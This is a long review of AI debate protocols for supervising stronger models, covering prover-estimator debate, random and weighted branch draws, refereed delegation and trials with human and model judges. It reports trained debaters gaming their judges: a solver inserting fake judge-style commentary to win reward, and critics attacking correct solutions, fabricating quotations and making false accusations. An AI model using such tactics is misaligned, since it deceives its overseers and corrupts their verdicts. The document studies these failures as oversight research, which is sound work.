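- **Estimator:** Its accuracy stayed around 60%. Its Brier scores jumped up and down throughout training, within a slightly narrower range than those of an untrained estimator tested on 300 questions.
- **Claimant:** Its average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. A measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model stayed almost flat.

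Some of the untrained estimator's scores looked perfect only because the software recorded a zero when the estimator failed to give a valid probability.

Larger versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The 8-billion run took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities were near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

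Guan and Hou give no results for the version in which a challenger picks the subclaim, or for their other baseline, a single model that answers directly. They also don't report how often the trained system chose the right answer, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the claimant or the challenger should choose.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what this kind of training teaches a model, and that the failures are structural rather than a product of small scale. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The claimant hardly changed, so it never really tried the strategies that the incentives are meant to reward or discourage. They themselves list the size of the models, the shallow debates and the lack of any test with hidden flaws among their study's limitations.

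Models this small can show that the rules of the game aren't enough to teach a debater how to divide a claim, but they can't show much about obfuscation, because a claimant that can't break a question about a story into relevant parts can't hide a flaw in one of them. The estimator's 50% answers also differ from the uncertainty that the theory relies on. In the example with ten subclaims, the estimator's 10% estimates come from knowing that exactly one subclaim is flawed but not which one.

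Guan and Hou propose running a future experiment in stages. Researchers would first make sure the verdicts at the leaves are reliable, then collect sensible subclaims, and then train the estimator on those alone. Both debaters would learn together only after that, and tests with deeply hidden flaws would come last. This would make a failure much easier to interpret, because in the first experiment poor subclaims, unreliable verdicts and a weak estimator could each have caused the others.

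### Related training experiments

Two newer projects train or optimise stronger debaters, but neither uses the full protocol. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* cites prover-estimator debate as one reason for giving the two sides different jobs. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy criticises it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges, but none of the models divides the claim or states probabilities.

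The proposer's accuracy rose during training, and with the weak judge it rose more than when the proposer trained without a critic. So reinforcement learning on a debate game can work with a model of this size, although the published comparison used only one run of each protocol, on problems that are easy to mark.

The critic, however, learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In one version, the critic agreed with the proposer until its final turn, then attacked the solution when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong, so it had no reason to be honest. An estimator that called every claim false would lose points to an honest claimant with a stable argument. A prover-estimator experiment with models of this size could test whether that penalty is enough to prevent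 the same behaviour.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* uses no training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions and many critiques of each, and the researchers selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions, solutions selected with a critic were generally more accurate than those selected by the judge's opinion alone. Selecting for stronger critiques made no clear further difference.

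This matters for prover-estimator debate, because its soundness theorem depends on an estimator that adapts to the claimant. But the result may not carry over, because the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to help, and the method couldn't detect small improvements. The method is also expensive, at about $500 a question with three turns, and the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of turns. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in using its next experiments to study protocols that split a problem into simpler subclaims.

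## Choosing at random

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that knows about as much as the claimant. If the subclaim is instead drawn at random from all of them, neither side has to know where the flaw is, and a liar can't steer the debate away from it. If each side nominates a subclaim and the draw is only between those two, each side still steers the debate about half the time.

However, a random draw usually misses the flaw. In the 64-leaf example, it finds the flaw on average once in 64 tries. Random choice is practical only when a lie depends on many false subclaims, or when the argument is small enough to repeat the draw many times.

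### Fixing the argument before the draw

The claimant must commit to its subclaims, and to its answer for each, before the draw. If it knew that branch 3 would be drawn, it could put the flaw in branch 2. If it could still edit the argument after the draw, it could repair branch 3 and move the flaw to another branch.

In a recursive debate, the claimant can commit to one level at a time. It writes the subclaims, one is chosen at random, and the claimant then writes the level below. Seeing which subclaim was chosen doesn't help a lying claimant whose answer to it is false, because nothing it writes below can make that answer true.

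A protocol without a challenger needs a stronger commitment. In one design by Chen and colleagues, the claimant first lists every question and answer in a long computation. The claimant then sends the judge a short code calculated from the whole list, along with a cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The judge picks random positions in the list, and the claimant reveals those entries with evidence that they match the code. A claimant with limited computing time can't realistically change an entry after the judge has picked it.

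Choosing at random works for computations whose result would stay the same if a few answers were wrong. If up to 5% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, a liar has to give more than 5% wrong answers to change it, and 40 random checks miss all of them less than 13% of the time.

Neither side should control the draw. If the claimant controls it, the judge will never see the flaw. If a hostile challenger controls it, they could pretend that the draw had landed on a true leaf that looks false, and the judge might mistakenly reject it. This would do no harm if judges made no mistakes, because an honest claimant can defend every branch. The debaters can produce a fair draw by each secretly choosing a number and adding the two, as in doubly-efficient debate.

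### How many false subclaims a lie needs

If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, one false subclaim makes it false, and choosing uniformly at random finds that subclaim with probability 1/q. Over d levels, the probability falls to 1/q^d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is too rare for training, since the challenger catches a flaw in only about one of every q^d debates. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, that is one debate in a million.

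A majority rule can make a random draw much more likely to find a flaw. In the example from Li and colleagues, a claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. If the claim that a majority support it is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad. A random draw from the 66 then finds a bad paper at least 17 times in 66, or about 26% of the time.

The draw leaves out the 33 papers that the claimant already counts against itself. A mistake about one of those can't help the lie, because it would mean that more papers support the assumption than the claimant says. Including them would cut the chance from 26% to 17%.

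| Rule for 99 subclaims | Claimant's answers | Fewest wrong answers if it is lying | Lowest chance that the draw picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 99 true | 1 | 1% |
| A majority must be true | 50 true | 1 | 2% |
| A majority must be true | 66 true | 17 | 26% |
| A majority must be true | 99 true | 50 | 51% |
| One must be true | 1 true | 1 | 100% |
| One must be true | None true | 1 | 1% |

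The last two rows use the same aggregation rule but have opposite results. Suppose each subclaim is that a certain part of a program contains a bug. A claimant who says that the program has a bug can rely on a single part, so the draw always selects it. A claimant who says that the program has no bugs relies on all 99 parts, so the draw is unlikely to find a lie about one of them. An argument's sensitivity therefore depends on the claimant's answers as well as on the rule.

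Claimants can sometimes make an argument less sensitive to a single error by claiming less. If 50 supporting papers make a bare majority, one bad paper overturns it. If everyone would accept the assumption with only 40 supporting papers, a liar would need 11 bad papers among the 50, and drawing one paper at random would find a bad one 22% of the time. The parties would have to agree on the lower threshold before the debate.

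### Weighting the draw

Choosing each subclaim with equal odds works badly when an argument relies on some subclaims more than others. Suppose a company may release a program if its backup system works and at least one of two security tests was valid. The claimant says the backup works and both tests were valid. The claim that the company may release the program is false if the backup fails or both tests were invalid.

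Choosing a subclaim at random with equal odds finds a failed backup only a third of the time. Giving the backup a 50% chance and each test a 25% chance finds either lie at least half the time.

Li and colleagues calculate these odds from fractional block sensitivity, a measure that computer scientists developed to study how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all the claimant's answers to them would reverse the verdict on the claim above them. In the example, the backup alone is a sensitive block, and so are the two tests together. Any larger set that contains one of these is also a sensitive block.

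To find ρ, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. For every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The largest total weight that meets this condition is the fractional block sensitivity:

ρ = max Σ_B w_B, with Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i

In the release example, the backup gets a weight of 1 and the pair of tests also gets 1, so ρ is 2. ρ is roughly the number of separate places where a liar could hide a fatal set of flaws.

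This kind of problem is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight t_i of zero or more to each subclaim instead of each block. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the total should be as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, with Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

Here the backup gets a weight of 1 and each test gets ½, so the total is again 2. Dividing each weight by the total gives the odds of 50%, 25% and 25%.

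For the vote among 99 papers, each of the 66 that the claimant counts as support gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The program is harder to solve for an irregular rule with many subclaims, because it has one condition for every sensitive block, and 99 subclaims can form about 6 × 10^29 sets.

### A protocol based on the weighted draw

Li and colleagues built a protocol on these odds, which they call FBS debate after the initials of fractional block sensitivity. Before the debate, the parties agree on the aggregation rule, the number of levels and an upper limit for ρ. The claimant answers the main question, and each round then has three steps:

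1. The claimant divides the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. It loses at once if these answers, under the aggregation rule, don't lead to the answer it has already given for the current claim.
2. The challenger calculates ρ for the claimant's answers. If ρ is above the limit, the claimant loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws a subclaim, using the odds from the dual, and the debate moves to it.

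At the leaf, the claimant wins if its answer matches the judge's.

The challenger only has to understand how the subclaims fit together, not decide whether any of them is true. An honest claimant wins every run if it answers each subclaim correctly and keeps ρ within the limit.

At each level, the draw picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. To prove this, suppose the claimant's answer to the current claim is wrong but has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims the claimant answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers to every subclaim would have led to the correct answer for the claim.

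Correcting all the answers in B would reverse the verdict on the claim, so B is a sensitive block. The dual therefore gives the subclaims in B a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to ρ, so the chance of drawing a member of B is at least 1/ρ.

If the randomly chosen subclaim is in B, the claimant has to defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, a lying claimant loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The proof doesn't depend on what either side knows about B, so this bound holds even if nobody can find the flaw.

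### How many runs it takes

An argument with 99 subclaims at each of three levels has 970,299 leaves. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 191 runs catch it with 95% probability. At one minute per leaf, the judge needs a little over three hours for those runs, compared with almost two years to read every leaf. The claimant answers 297 subclaims in each run, or about 57,000 in all, instead of the 980,000 in the full tree.

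The number of runs rises quickly with both sensitivity and depth.

| Limit on ρ | Runs for 95% with three levels | Runs for 95% with six levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 191 |
| 4 | 191 | About 12,300 |
| 10 | About 3,000 | About 3 million |

A low limit on ρ doesn't exclude every obfuscated argument. In the logical construction of Barnes and Christiano, each claim needs both of its two subclaims, so ρ is only 2. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and random choice needs 3,067 runs to find it with 95% probability. The judge would do better to read every leaf. Random choice saves work only if ρ is well below the number of branches.

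The 95% figure also assumes that the judge rejects a claim after a single loss. If either an honest claimant or the judge gets 1% of the leaves wrong, the claimant will probably lose at least one of the 191 runs, even though a majority rule could easily tolerate these errors.

The judge could allow a few losses instead. With ρ at most 4 and three levels, a liar loses at least 1.6% of its runs. The judge needs about 4,300 runs to distinguish that from an honest claimant's 1% loss rate with 95% reliability, still far fewer than the number of leaves.

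An honest claimant loses only when the judge makes mistakes that the claimant can't predict. In the proof, the correct answer at a leaf is whatever the judge would answer, so a claimant who expects the judge to misread a supporting paper can list it as unsupportive. With 66 supporting papers, there will still be a majority.

### The least work any protocol needs

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better without further assumptions. If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the main claim is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 questions, as in the 64-leaf tree. FBS debate asks 191, a little over three times as many.

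For the proof, suppose we pick a sensitive block B at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B. Each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in that block, so however a checker divides its questions among the subclaims, the block receives on average at most 1/ρ of the questions. At least one block must receive no more than this average, and a liar can hide its false subclaims there.

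The same argument applies inside each branch of the block, so over d levels the liar can put the lie somewhere that receives at most 1/ρ^d of the questions. A checker that asks ten questions about a tree with ρ = 4 and three levels therefore has at most a 10 in 64 chance of noticing the lie.

This result treats the challenger and the judge as a single checker. The checker can talk to the claimant but has only black-box access to human judgment, so it can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers at most one question, which is consistent with the limit because the challenger has to work through all q^d leaves itself.

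The proof also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If they were all the same question, one answer would settle the debate. Real arguments probably fall in between. For example, a program might call the same library function in a thousand places, and a person who has checked one call can draw conclusions about the other 999.

The limit therefore doesn't make random choice the best rule for every debate. A challenger that can recognise a false branch from experience has more information than the proof assumes, and may need only one run. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could get past the limit by using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant, perhaps by exploiting the limits on the claimant's computing power. They also consider relaxing the black-box assumption, but doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

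### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

The two protocols accept the same arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their revision that their stability condition is the same as a limit on fractional block sensitivity (FBS). In their protocol, a lying estimator tries to spread a large error about the main claim over the subclaims. In FBS debate, a lying claimant tries to place its false subclaims where they are least likely to be drawn. The same linear program limits how well either strategy can succeed.

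| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the branch | The claimant, after seeing the estimator's probabilities | A weighted draw |
| Honest claimant with a stable argument | Earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average | Wins every run |
| Lying claimant | Earns almost nothing on average over many questions | Loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d, on every question |
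| Argument that is too sensitive | Earns an honest claimant little | Loses at once |
| Main work for the opponent | Finding probabilities for all combinations of answers | Calculating ρ and the odds |

FBS debate has the stronger guarantees. It is also simpler to run, especially when an argument has many subclaims. With 99 papers, for example, the bound on the estimator's size is far too large to be useful, but an FBS challenger only has to divide 66 by 17 and draw a paper.

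However, the random draw makes no use of the challenger's information about where the flaw is. An estimator can give a suspect subclaim a low probability, but an FBS challenger has to choose according to the odds even if it has found an obvious mistake.

A designer could draw branches at random in some runs and let the challenger choose them in others. This doesn't weaken completeness, because an honest claimant in FBS debate wins whichever branch the challenger picks. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 191 runs of each kind would keep the 95% guarantee. A challenger that could see the flaw would usually win the first run in which it chose. Li and colleagues don't propose this combination, and it would be riskier if the challenger could mislead the judge.

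### A debater who tosses coins

Computer scientists studied debates against a random opponent 25 years before AI debate was proposed. In a 1993 report by Condon and colleagues, Player 1 tries to convince a judge that a claim is true, while Player 0 chooses every move by tossing coins. The judge also tosses a few coins, then reads only a fixed number of bits from the debate, however long it is. Player 1 has a strategy that always convinces the judge of a true claim, but the judge accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, whatever Player 1 does.

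Condon and colleagues proved that debates with random choices can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports the same result for debates between two powerful players. The researchers used the random version to show that it is hard even to approximate the answers to some problems involving chance, such as a player's best odds of winning solitaire Mah-Jongg when some tiles are hidden.

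Results of this kind depend on rewriting the problem in algebra so that an error in one place shows up almost everywhere. They don't mean that random choice can check an argument in the form the claimant wrote it, as the 64-leaf tree shows.

Each of the 64 leaves can be given a six-digit binary number and a value, 1 if the leaf is true and 0 if it is false. Exactly one polynomial in six variables, with no variable raised to a power above one, gives every leaf's value when the leaf's digits are used as the variables. The polynomial also has values at points where some variables are neither 0 nor 1. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near one million, changing one leaf from true to false changes the polynomial's value at all but about six in every million points, so a judge who tests one random point will almost certainly detect the change.

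A judge can calculate the value at such a point if the problem is a formula, but there is no formula for human judgments. A person can decide whether leaf 17 is true, but a point whose first coordinate is 52,318 doesn't correspond to any claim a person could judge. The value there combines the judgments on all 64 leaves, so somebody would need all 64 to calculate it.

Irving raised a similar problem in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. Rewriting a claim in this way would produce plenty of extra evidence for it, but the claimant must also know the correct answers to the new claims. Condon and colleagues avoid this problem by giving Player 1 unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

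Chen and colleagues describe a case where the algebra helps. If the answers come from a source that already follows a suitable polynomial, the judge can check a long computation by asking that source one random question. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgment. They also cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation with black-box calls. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

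### Whether to distrust fragile arguments

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough for random checking. They point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. In FBS debate, an expert whose only argument is too sensitive loses before the judge examines any leaf.

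Li and colleagues reply that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step and would collapse if one of them were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same case, and cite empirical science and legal arguments as areas where many pieces of uncertain evidence usually support a conclusion together.

Arithmetic supports this reply when the judgments really are uncertain. If an argument needs 50 independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 8%, even if the claimant is honest. If a claim instead rests on 66 of 99 papers and each assessment is 95% reliable, about three of the 66 will be wrong, far fewer than the 17 needed to overturn the majority.

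The reply is weaker when the subject itself makes an argument fragile. Even if a reviewer can assess each part of a program with near certainty, the claim that the program has no hidden backdoor is false if any part contains one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting code with many tests that are convincing together even if no single one is. This should work for ordinary bugs that several tests would reveal, but code with a backdoor that responds only to one secret input could pass them all.

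A judge can read every step of a small fragile argument, and a proof checker can check a large mathematical one. That leaves arguments that are large, fragile and dependent on expert judgment, like the physics arguments in the OpenAI trials. When subclaims are chosen at random, the judge has no good way to accept the honest arguments of this kind.

A designer who uses FBS debate should therefore take a loss for excessive sensitivity to mean that the answer was not proved, rather than as evidence that it is false. For some questions, neither "yes" nor "no" may have a stable argument, so a claimant would lose whichever answer it gave.

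How often this would happen is an open question, and the answer matters for any safety argument that relies on these protocols. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for example, depends on a protocol that needs stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a co-author, has suggested a way to measure how often debaters can find them. The debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain why one approach is more natural for a textbook. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that claim would look like.

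## Letting the judge choose, by fixed rule or by discretion

A random draw ignores everything the judge can see. If two parties have run the same exact calculation and got different results, the judge can do much better by comparing their records to find the first step where they differ. The judge can do this by following a fixed rule, without forming an opinion about who is right. A judge can also use its own discretion, as an examiner does when deciding what to ask next, but that is much harder to defend.

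### Finding the disagreement by halving

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the fixed rule for cloud computing. In their method, called refereed delegation, a client with a weak computer asks several servers to run the same program. If the results differ, the client acts as referee, and it gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest.

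Suppose the program takes 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576. Two servers start from the same input and report different results. One is lying and departs from the correct computation at step 700,001. The referee asks both for the state of the computation, meaning everything in memory, at the halfway point. If the states match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. The referee then halves the remaining range in the same way.

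| Round | Step compared | Do the servers agree? | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | No | 700,000 to 700,001 |

After 20 rounds, the servers agree on the state at step 700,000 and disagree about the next one. The referee runs that step and sees which server is right. Checking one step at random would have had about a one in a million chance of picking it.

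The liar can influence where the search ends but can't avoid being caught. If it reports the true state at step 786,432, for example, the search moves to the last quarter of the program. But the remaining range always starts with a state that both servers accept and ends with one they dispute. Once the range is a single step, the liar has to claim that a correct state leads to a wrong one. In the 64-leaf tree, by contrast, a liar who controlled the path could steer to a true branch.

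The state may fill gigabytes, so each server sends a hash, a short code that prevents later changes, like the one in Chen and colleagues' design. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) goes further and has each party commit to its entire list of records before the search begins. Each party arranges its hashes in a tree, so that one code at the top fixes everything below. At each level, the verifier asks both parties for the two codes underneath and moves to the first one on which the parties disagree.

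In the halving game of 2018, the challenger had to say which half contained the lie. In refereed delegation, the challenger reports its own state at the midpoint, and the judge compares it with the other side's report to pick the half. The challenger no longer chooses the half, but it must still know the correct state at every midpoint. If neither side can find the prime factors of RSA-2048, the honest side has no answer of its own to compare with the liar's claim that they aren't below X. The fixed rule therefore doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments.

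The method is practical when the challenger can do the work. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a longer account of the research, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum describe a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, which they tested on live cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than protocols with a single untrusted server.

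### Disputes on blockchains

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can take the referee's place, as in *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*. Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and report the results to it, use dispute systems based on the same idea. In Optimism's dispute game, the players direct the dispute by attacking a claim to move to the earlier part of the computation or defending it to move to the later part. The contract enforces the rules and runs the final disputed step.

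When anyone may join a dispute, a liar can do harm without winning. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how Canetti and his co-authors extended their method to many parties. The referee searches for a step where the remaining parties first disagree, runs that step, and eliminates everyone who got it wrong. It repeats this until the remaining parties agree on the final result.

If every liar presents a different false history, each search may eliminate only one of them. Suppose 50 liars join a dispute about a program with 2^20 steps, and every round takes a day. The honest party wins every time, but the dispute could last 1,000 days. Arbitrum's BoLD ("bounded liquidity delay") protocol is designed largely to limit this kind of stalling. A debate protocol with several claimants or challengers would face the same problem, and would need deadlines or deposits as well as a sound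 rule for choosing the branch.

### What ordinary arguments lack

Refereed delegation requires that each state of the computation have only one correct next state. Two honest servers then always produce identical records, so a mismatch proves that one of them is wrong. But two honest experts asked why a bridge is unsafe would write different arguments. One might start with the steel and the other with the traffic, so the judge would have no matching halfway points to compare.

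Agreement is no more reliable than disagreement. In the OpenAI trials, both debaters could accept a sentence about "the iceberg" and mean different things by it. Comparing hashes of the sentence would show a match and miss the dispute.

The referee must also be able to check the last step. It can run one instruction of a program, but it may not be able to tell whether one inference in a physics argument is valid. Neural networks cause a related difficulty, even though computers run them. *Refereed Learning* considers a verifier that has only black-box access to a model and wants to check a claim about the model's properties. According to that paper, the known protocols for refereed delegation don't appear to apply directly.

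A debate in ordinary language could still borrow part of the method. The claimant would list the subclaims, the challenger would give each one a probability of being true, and the judge would have to pick the subclaim on which the two sides differ most. In the 64-leaf tree, the claimant gives every branch 100%. A challenger who knows where the flaw is gives the false branch 0% at each level, so the judge reaches the false leaf every time. A challenger who knows only that one of the four branches is false gives each 75%, and the rule produces a four-way tie.

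This version would work exactly when letting the challenger choose works, because the challenger's numbers determine the outcome. Its one practical advantage is that the challenger can't argue for the judge to examine a particular branch.

### When the judge uses its own judgement

A judge with discretion reads the subclaims, may hear from both sides, and decides which one to examine. Neither party controls the choice, so a lying claimant can't pick a true subclaim to defend, and a hostile challenger can't pick the one that is hardest to explain. The judge also knows things that the parties don't, such as which terms it finds confusing and which step it would never have accepted without being told. Some appeal courts can also choose which questions they will answer.

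But the judge knows less than either debater, which is why the debate is needed, and its confusion is a poor guide to where the flaw is. Honest physics arguments can be long and hard to follow, and a liar can make a false step look obvious. A judge who always examines the subclaim it understands least will therefore spend its time on true subclaims that are difficult and miss false ones that seem simple.

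A liar can also learn the judge's habits. Suppose the judge picks the most technical of four branches 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A liar who notices this writes the flaw in plain language. Over three levels, the judge then reaches the false leaf only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while choosing at random with equal odds would reach it 1.6% of the time. Any habit leaves at least one branch with less than an equal share of attention, so a judge with no insight into where the flaw is does worse by following a habit the liar knows than by choosing at random.

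The remaining objection is that the parties can talk the judge into a choice. A lying claimant who can't pick the branch may still steer the judge toward a true one by making it look suspicious. Letting a more capable model choose would reduce this danger only if people could trust that model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 study at New York University, makes this point when it compares debate with legal systems in which a neutral magistrate leads the investigation. An AI could take the magistrate's role only if its developers could directly reward it for seeking the truth, and debate exists because they don't know how to do that.

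### Trials with judges who asked questions

In the New York University trials, judges could steer the debate. Each judge had to answer a question about a science-fiction story without having read it. Two debaters who had the full text defended different answers and could show the judge short quotations. After every round, the judge could write up to 750 characters to ask questions, give an view of the dispute, or tell a debater what still needed proof. The judge also gave a current probability for each answer, which both debaters could see, and either ended the debate or accepted a small score deduction to continue.

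Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions with a single human adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0.

Judges could ask questions in both arrangements, so the ten-point difference comes from having an opponent present. With one adviser, only the judge could decide what to probe, and this often failed. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge didn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Dishonest human advisers fooled their judges 40% of the time. One tactic participants passed on to each other was for the adviser to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

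The roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in debates also suggest how well judges would choose branches. More than one cause could apply to the same debate.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater didn't use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The liar played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
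| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |

The third cause is the most worrying for a judge who picks the branches they doubt most. In those debates, the false answer fitted what the judge already believed, so the judge would have had little reason to examine it.

The experienced judges had full discretion, and they learned to make some of their choices at random. In the participants' feedback sessions, they recommended asking an adviser to extend particular quotations by line number, including passages picked at random from parts of the story that the adviser hadn't mentioned.

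In earlier pilots, the researchers did not let the judge intervene, and debates ran until both debaters agreed to stop. Debaters weren't sure whether they had answered a point well enough, and dishonest debaters could bait their opponents into arguing it again. Judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters tended to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. This is a good reason to let judges speak, but the researchers give no accuracy figures for these pilots, and judges could interact in all of the main trials.

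Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did make the comparison, using the same kind of reading task with language models as debaters and people as judges. In the static version, judges read a finished three-round debate. In the interactive version, they could comment after each round, for instance to point out a sub-problem or ask one debater a question. The 21 judges who passed the screening made 953 judgments in the test phase across all the protocols.

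Accuracy was identical in the two versions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since interaction should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. When they reviewed the judges' mistakes, they found that the most common cause was weak arguing by the debater with the correct answer, usually through poor choice of quotations. This probably explains why interaction didn't help, since a judge can ask for better evidence but can't know which passage to ask for.

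The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because with around 200 judgments per protocol, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points. The judges' comments also didn't bind the debaters, who could answer a question briefly and return to their own cases. In a recursive debate, a judge who selects a branch removes all the others from discussion.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) included a preliminary trial in which a language-model judge asked questions. The debaters were larger models from the same family as Qwen3.5-35B. The trial found no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers dropped the feature.

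### Judges who check and judges who summarise

That study's main experiments concern the final verdict. A stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the stronger model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison version, the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic.

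The table gives the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. It also gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts that a review of the transcripts found to rest on the judge's own checks.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
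| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of working through them. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended on the prompt's wording, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Later rounds of argument had no measurable effect on the verdicts.

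Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. Qwen3.5-35B, a judge that almost always did its own check, had a recall (the share of cases that it identified correctly) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics are wrong more often on questions that the judge would also find hard, so the critic's influence can't account for the whole drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping, even though the judge was prompted to verify the solution for itself.

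### What training does to a judge

These debaters were untrained. Training gives debaters a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured what weaknesses they find. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In one version, the model received a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and gained whatever reward the solver lost.

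Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. Its accuracy improved early in training and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It began inserting remarks that imitated the judge's commentary, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

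In early experiments with no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every time by writing at great length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The team then restricted criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but may have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors.

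Even under the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable again, although the solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

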